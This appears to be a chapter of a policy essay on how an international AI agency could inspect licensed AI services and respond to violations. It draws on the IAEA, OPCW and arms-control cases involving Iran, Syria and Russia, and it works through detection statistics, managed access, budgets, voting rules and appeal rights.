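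Inspectors may still fail to notice a breach at a site they visit. If they recognise one 70 per cent of the time, the agency's chance of detecting at least one of the five sites breaking the rules in a given year falls to about 53 per cent.

Even a modest rate of false alarms would be a serious problem. On average, the 40 visits will include one offender and 39 compliant sites. If inspectors wrongly flag 10 per cent of the compliant sites, they will produce an average of 3.9 false flags and 0.7 true ones, so only about 15 per cent of flagged companies will have done anything wrong. An agency that announced a violation after one inspection would usually be accusing an innocent company, and would soon lose its members' trust.

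A flag should therefore lead to a second inspection, and the quality of that inspection matters a great deal.

| Stage | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first inspection | 0.70 | 3.90 | 15% |
| After a second one of the same quality | 0.49 | 0.39 | 56% |
| After a more thorough second one | 0.67 | 0.04 | 94% |

The last row assumes that the thorough inspection detects 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of compliant sites. Since the agency would need fewer than five such inspections a year on average, it could send its best people and let them stay longer. The table also assumes that the two inspections' errors are independent. If a faulty test caused the first false flag, a second team using the same test would probably repeat the error, so that team should use different methods.

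Baker and colleagues recommend an even easier first step, asking the company about oddities in its records. Many will have an innocent cause that an engineer can explain in an afternoon. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can concentrate on the site or activity in doubt.

Follow-up visits do not find offenders that the first round missed. Doubling the number of random inspections to 80 would raise the chance of detecting a breach from 53 to 81 per cent, at twice the cost. Choosing sites more carefully could raise it further with only the original 40 visits. Suppose that complaints, records and whistleblowers point to 50 suspicious sites, including four of the five offenders. If inspectors visited 30 of those and 10 of the other 150, their chance of detecting a breach would be about 90 per cent.

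That calculation assumes very good information. An agency that relied on suspicion alone might keep inspecting the same unpopular companies, so it should also choose some sites at random to give every site a chance of inspection. If the same five breaches continued and the agency drew a new random sample every year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one within three years.

### Privacy, trade secrets and managed access

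The random sample includes only declared sites. To inspect other sites, inspectors need a right to enter on suspicion. Both kinds of visit could expose secrets, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security. They cite it as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, since effective checks might have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

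The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most useful rules for this problem. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any location in another party's territory, and the other party may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

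Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the team to test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, or to choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

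Some of this would work for AI without much change. Belfield suggests that inspectors of the largest data centres check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. But at the Toronto company the computers hold nearly all the evidence, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can still test the air after its staff have logged off the computers. The treaty should let the company hide its source code and customers' names at first, but require it to run an agreed set of searches on its records while inspectors watch. The inspectors could ask how many scans of live systems took place without a consent form on file. If the answer is zero and a random check confirms it, they need not see anything more.

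Customers also have an interest in how long those records are kept. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting them and storing them in the customer's own country, keeping them for only a short time, or keeping only a random sample. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model, so privacy is the main reason to limit it. The Toronto service could sensibly keep everything for the 30 days recommended earlier, then delete all but the consent forms and a random sample, so that inspectors who come every three months still have records to examine.

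By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments have reasons to hold back, since a request is a public accusation, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

The IAEA uses short-notice access much more because the agency itself decides when to ask for it. Under the stronger inspections, it can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with only two hours' notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 such visits that year, among 3,011 verifications in the field. An AI agency should follow this example. Its director-general could order a short-notice inspection on credible evidence or at a member's request, and the board could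 stop it by a three-quarters vote, which would take 27 votes on a 35-seat board. The company should have to preserve all its records as soon as it receives notice.

All of these rights depend on a government granting access. In February 2026, the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict there. By June it had resumed with a single routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA, 2026). An AI agency would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors in such a case because it could keep testing online services from abroad, but it would lose access to company records and to anything not on sale.

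### Staff and money

In the mid-2020s, the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which went to verification. The OPCW had about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 inspections of chemical companies a year and also oversaw the destruction of weapons.

The IAEA's workload was steady from 2023 to 2025. Xinhua reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025. The IAEA reports more than 3,000 in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023, inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field on a similar number of visits, or slightly under five days per visit, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

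These figures allow a rough estimate for an AI agency. Assume it has 60 members and 200 licensed services, each with one declared site. Each year it makes 40 random inspections, about five follow-up visits and 15 visits prompted by complaints or other evidence. Each visit takes four people five days, plus twice as much time for preparation and analysis. The agency audits every national regulator once every three years, with five people spending ten days on site and twice as long in the office. It also tests each service every three months.

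| Task | Number a year | Working days for each | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Audits of regulators | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Tests of services | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
| All tasks | | | 8,200 |

If each person works 200 days a year, the agency needs 41 inspectors and testers. The IAEA's safeguards department has had roughly three staff for every inspector, including analysts, technicians and managers. With the same ratio, the AI agency would employ about 120 people. At €200,000 each, including travel and offices, they would cost €24 million a year. Another €10 million for computing and secure facilities would bring the total to €34 million, less than half of the OPCW's budget.

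The estimate depends most on the number of licensed services. If there were 2,000 services, inspected at the same rate, site visits alone would require 180 inspectors. Salaries could also be much higher, since the agency would compete with AI companies for people who can test advanced models. If the 41 inspectors and testers cost €400,000 each, the total would rise to about €42 million. The estimate leaves out the national regulators, which would do most of the checking and probably cost their governments far more than the agency would.

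Even €34 million is a lot compared with the budgets of existing AI institutes, such as Australia's, which has A$29.9 million for four years. The Lowy Institute's essay argues that countries like Australia should nevertheless take a leading part in verification, because they have no leading AI companies to favour and no advanced programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. It concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. The agency could send mixed teams, with no inspectors from the inspected company's country or a direct competitor's. That would exclude many of the people who know most about advanced models, so the agency would have to train inspectors from other countries before the first licences came into force.

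## Responding to violations

An agency that finds a violation usually has to rely on others to stop it. Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that the IAEA inspects and reports but cannot punish a state. Enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and on what the major powers want. The OPCW can do a little more because its members can suspend a state's rights. Drafters of an extension could give the agency stronger powers, but the right powers depend on who has broken the rules.

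### Companies, negligent governments and governments that cheat

Suppose the Toronto company lets customers scan live systems without the owners' consent and forges the consent forms. Canada's regulator can fine the company, suspend the service or withdraw the licence, and prosecutors can charge whoever forged the forms. The agency only has to check that Canada acts and warn other members in case the company reopens abroad under another name. Gutierrez (2024) favours this kind of delegation in *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency*. He would give a multilateral body the power to enforce its rules, but let it deputise public institutions, often country by country, to cover more ground.

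A government that fails to regulate may lack either the means or the will. If a regulator with four employees keeps missing deadlines, lending it some testers will do more good than a penalty. If a well-staffed regulator ignores a dozen documented complaints about extortionists, the agency should withdraw the regulator's certificate, and other members should stop accepting the regulator's licences.

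The most serious offender is a government that runs a prohibited application itself, for example by using AI to design a virus as a weapon. The evidence will be secret, and no domestic regulator will stop the government, so only other states can put pressure on it.

Some governments will try to pass off deliberate violations as negligence by using criminals they protect to carry them out. International law holds a state responsible for the acts of private people it directs or controls, but control is very hard to prove. The treaty should therefore penalise a failure to investigate, which is much easier to prove, and keep the heaviest penalties for cases with good evidence that the state directed the violation.

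### Five responses

| Response | Legal basis it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | A treaty clause that obliges members to answer by a deadline | Nobody, if the director-general can send it alone |
| Published finding | A power to publish, and a voting rule for declaring a violation | A large enough minority of the board |
| Loss of voting rights or benefits | A suspension clause in the treaty | A large enough minority of the board or assembly |
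| Limits on trade or chips | A treaty duty or members' own export laws, and an exception to world trade rules | Any exporting government that declines to apply them |
| Referral to the Security Council | A reporting clause for the referral, and the UN Charter for whatever the Council orders | A minority of the board can stop the referral, and any permanent member can veto sanctions |

A request for an explanation takes little effort and will often settle the matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer another member's questions. In October 2021, 45 states used this right to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied two days later, largely with questions of its own. An AI treaty should specify what an answer must contain, such as the records of the service concerned.

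It would help to publish the facts separately from the verdict. The director-general could publish what inspectors saw, or that a government turned them away, without anyone's permission. The board would vote only on whether the facts amount to a violation. Article III of MIRI's draft treaty has the executive council report compliance matters to a conference of all the parties. This lets more states judge the accused government, but a full conference takes longer to assemble than a board.

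Losing votes or benefits hurts only a state that values them. An agency with a dual mandate has more to withdraw than the OPCW, including computing time and training. But it should not withdraw everything. Cutting a country's hospitals off from services that find software flaws would punish the likely victims of an attack for their government's behaviour.

Trade limits can be a much harsher penalty. But restricting trade in chips requires the cooperation of the few countries that make them, and would have very little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. World trade rules allow restrictions that protect essential security interests, but governments often disagree about when that exception applies. Members could avoid this dispute among themselves by agreeing in the treaty not to challenge penalties it authorises.

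Referral puts the case before the UN Security Council, the only body that can legally bind every state. Sanctions need votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that even after the Council approves sanctions, each government has to apply them through its own laws and report back to the UN.

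### Iran

Iran has faced most of these responses twice. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions, which Russia and China supported. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

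That first round went reasonably well. Detection came late and from outsiders, but the agency had the legal power to refer the case, and the major powers were willing to act on it. Political will failed later, when the United States left the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying at the time. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

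The second round has gone much worse. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In June 2026, the Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It referred Iran on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the opponents and describes action by the Council as unlikely.

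The Council met on 27 October. *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports that Russia disputed the meeting's legality. The meeting went ahead because a veto does not apply to procedural decisions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes Iran's referral, its first in 20 years, as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

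By 19 November, little had changed. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Nobody outside Iran could account for the country's highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming his country for the lost inspections reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He had earlier told the Board that the strikes made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA's director-general saw no technical obstacle. Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

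The agency noticed the refusal at once and had the power to report it, so the first failure was a lack of political will. Detection failed as a result, because the longer inspectors stay away, the less they can establish about where the uranium went.

The drafters of the 2015 deal had planned for a veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. A year later the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The drafters had protected the sanctions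 from a veto, but not the monitoring of whether states applied them.

The case also shows the limits of force. Nindler's proposal, which appears in *International AI Institutions*, would let the Security Council authorise force against an AI programme in extreme cases. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to find the uranium. A model's parameters are far easier to move than uranium, and a government can keep copies in several places.

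### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but kept using chemical weapons. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who was responsible for the attacks.

The OPCW's members then got around the veto by voting, 82 to 24, in June 2018 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In April 2020, its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had received this penalty before.

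The suspension did not make Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, cooperate. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that the inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's rule. On 9 July its Executive Council restored Syria's rights and approved plans to destroy some of the weapons. The Council restored the rights by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

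Political will failed in the Security Council, where Russia protected an ally. Detection was only partly successful, because investigators could show that attacks had taken place but part of the stockpile stayed hidden for more than a decade. The legal power to name those responsible was missing at first, and the members created it by a vote seven months after the old team closed. An AI treaty should give the agency this power from the beginning. Otherwise the agency would have to ask for it during a crisis, when the accused state's allies have the most reason to refuse.

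The penalty had some value because it gave the new government something to regain by cooperating and placed almost no burden on the other members. But the cooperation came about only because of a revolution.

### Russia

An agency can do much less about a permanent member of the UN Security Council, as Russia's case shows. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW considered the evidence presented to it "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official investigation. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a November 2023 election. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukraine contained a riot-control gas, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare, but it had no mandate to identify who had used it.

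Any member of the Convention could have requested a challenge inspection, but none did. Detection remained incomplete because governments chose not to use this legal power to investigate.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had no independent agency. A commission of the two countries handled disputes and could act only if both agreed. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, the United States declared it non-compliant in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. Both governments promised to keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other. The United States easily detected Russia's refusal of inspections, but the treaty gave it no legal power to act on the refusal, and Russia, which blamed Western support for Ukraine, had no political will to resume.

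The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and ran for some 16 years before the first important defector reached Britain in 1989. It went undetected in large part because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so nobody had the legal power to investigate.

### Can anyone coerce a permanent member?

These cases support a serious objection to the whole extension. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but not from votes on sanctions. The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, could therefore veto any penalty against themselves. A permanent member can also veto penalties against its allies, as happened with Syria.

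Defenders of such agencies reply that a finding still matters because it lets other states act together. The best evidence is Iran in 2006, when rival powers agreed on sanctions after a report from a technical agency. Syria's suspension is also good evidence, since 87 governments voted for it after an investigation by the OPCW's own team.

But states do not always wait for a finding. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in March on British evidence, before the OPCW confirmed the nature of the poison in April. American sanctions over Ukraine also rested on an American determination. Close allies will often act on each other's intelligence, so an international finding mainly influences governments that are undecided or distrust the accuser. More governments may be in that position with AI than with chemical weapons, because so few countries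 can test an advanced model themselves.

Findings can also help states act in ways the agency never wanted. Israel had planned its attack on Iran well before the IAEA Board's vote in June 2025, and the vote is unlikely to have caused the attack. Iran nevertheless accused the IAEA of supplying a pretext and stopped cooperating. An AI agency should state in every finding what its inspectors do not know, and that the finding does not authorise force.

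The reply is right but modest. Its practical value depends on whether other members can act without the Council's permission. If the American regulator licensed a dangerous service and refused to correct the mistake, the other members could stop accepting that licence and order their own companies not to buy the service. The developer would lose sales, which may influence Washington more than a resolution would. Nothing similar would work against a secret government laboratory with no customers. In that case, a treaty can offer only publicity and a chance that an insider reveals the work, so drafters should not promise more.

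### Protecting the accused

If other states are expected to act on a finding, it must also be fair, or the accused state will persuade many of them to ignore it. Mistakes are likely, since most first alarms from random inspections would be false.

The arbitration board in Gutierrez's proposal is a useful model because developers, as well as member states, could bring complaints to it. This right is unusual for developers, and without it the Toronto company would have to persuade Canada to take up its case, which Canada might decline to do for political reasons.

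The IAEA is a poor model for appeals. Its standard safeguards agreement sends most disputes to three arbitrators but expressly excludes the Board's findings of non-compliance, so an accused state can speak at the Board but cannot appeal its most important decision to the arbitrators. Civil aviation offers a better model because a state that loses a dispute before the International Civil Aviation Organization's council can appeal to the International Court of Justice. Four Arab states did so, unsuccessfully, in a dispute with Qatar that the court decided in 2020.

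An extension could give the accused these rights:

- **Notice.** The director-general names the rule, the service or site, and the dates, and allows 14 days for a reply except in an emergency.
- **Evidence.** The accused sees everything the board will see, apart from details that would identify a whistleblower or reveal how to exploit an unrepaired flaw.
- **Hearing.** The accused answers in writing and in person before the board votes, and an accused state does not vote on its own case.
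- **Appeal.** Three arbitrators decide within 30 days. Each side chooses one, and those two choose a chair from a third country.

Evidence will be the most difficult issue, because much of it will come from national intelligence. In 2008, the IAEA reported that it was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of the material about the country's alleged weapons studies. Iran called the documents forgeries, and outsiders could not judge who was right. An AI agency should be able to use such material to decide where to inspect, but should not base a finding on it alone. If a government will not let the accused see its evidence in any form, inspectors will have to find other evidence themselves.

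An appeal should delay a permanent penalty but not an emergency suspension, since an attack tool can do damage within the 30 days. The arbitrators should be able to overturn a finding, and the agency should then publish their decision as prominently as it published the accusation. The members, not the arbitrators, should decide how dangerous a listed application is. Otherwise, a company that lost the argument before the board would repeat it in every appeal.

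### A refused inspection

A scientist reports that a government laboratory in Ruritania, an invented member state, is using AI to design a virus as a weapon. The director-general orders a short-notice inspection. Ruritania refuses, saying the laboratory does secret military research on vaccines. The sample mandate excludes most military work, but it covers anything the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits, so the inspectors have a right to inspect the laboratory.

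What happens next depends on the voting rule. Suppose the 35-seat board divided as the IAEA's did over Iran in September 2026, with 23 members in favour of a penalty, three against, eight abstaining and one not voting.

| | Consensus | Two-thirds vote | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | One of the three opponents blocks it | Passes on votes cast, but falls one short if all 35 members count | Arbitrators confirm the refusal by day 10, without a board vote |
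| Penalty | None | Loss of votes and benefits from about day 30, after notice and a hearing | Loss of votes and benefits from day 10 |
| How Ruritania's friends can stop it | A single objection | 12 votes against | 24 votes to lift the penalty |
| Main danger | The refusal costs nothing | Governments abstain to avoid taking sides | A state with a good excuse suffers before anyone considers it |

If decisions require consensus, Ruritania can block a decision against it with the help of one other member, or by itself if it has a seat and may vote. Wasil and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Russia has obstructed updates to the group's control lists, and the other members cannot expel it, because every decision requires consensus and there is no procedure for expulsion. The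 agency could still publish the fact that Ruritania turned its inspectors away if the treaty lets the director-general do so alone.

The two-thirds rule works if the board counts only votes cast. With 23 members in favour, a motion against Ruritania would then fail only if all 12 other members voted against it. If the board counts all its members, the motion fails by one vote, and each of the eight abstaining governments can say it did not take sides.

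Automatic penalties are the quickest response, and they suit refusals to admit inspectors particularly well. Establishing whether a laboratory is making a weapon may take months, but a refusal is easy to prove. The penalty is only for the refusal and ends the day inspectors enter. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation provides a precedent, since it requires its assembly to suspend the voting power of any state found in default in a dispute.

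The arbitrators are there to judge excuses like Iran's. If Ruritania claims that the building is unsafe, they could give it ten days to offer something else, such as interviews with staff and a search of the laboratory's DNA orders. The penalty would be delayed only if the offer was genuine. Limits on chips and referral to the Security Council should still need two-thirds of votes cast, because they affect far more than the government that refused. Members are also unlikely to apply a heavy penalty that they never voted for.

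Ruritania might leave the treaty instead. North Korea refused an IAEA request to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993 and announced in March that it would quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council only called on it to comply. North Korea suspended that withdrawal, announced another in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should require a year's notice to leave and keep the inspection order and the penalties in force until then.

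Even the automatic version gives Ruritania ten days before it loses anything, and staff can delete a model and its records in minutes. The treaty should therefore treat destroying records after notice as a separate violation. If Ruritania admits inspectors on day 20 and they find a vaccine laboratory with empty computers, it should get its benefits back for letting them in but still have to explain why the computers are empty.
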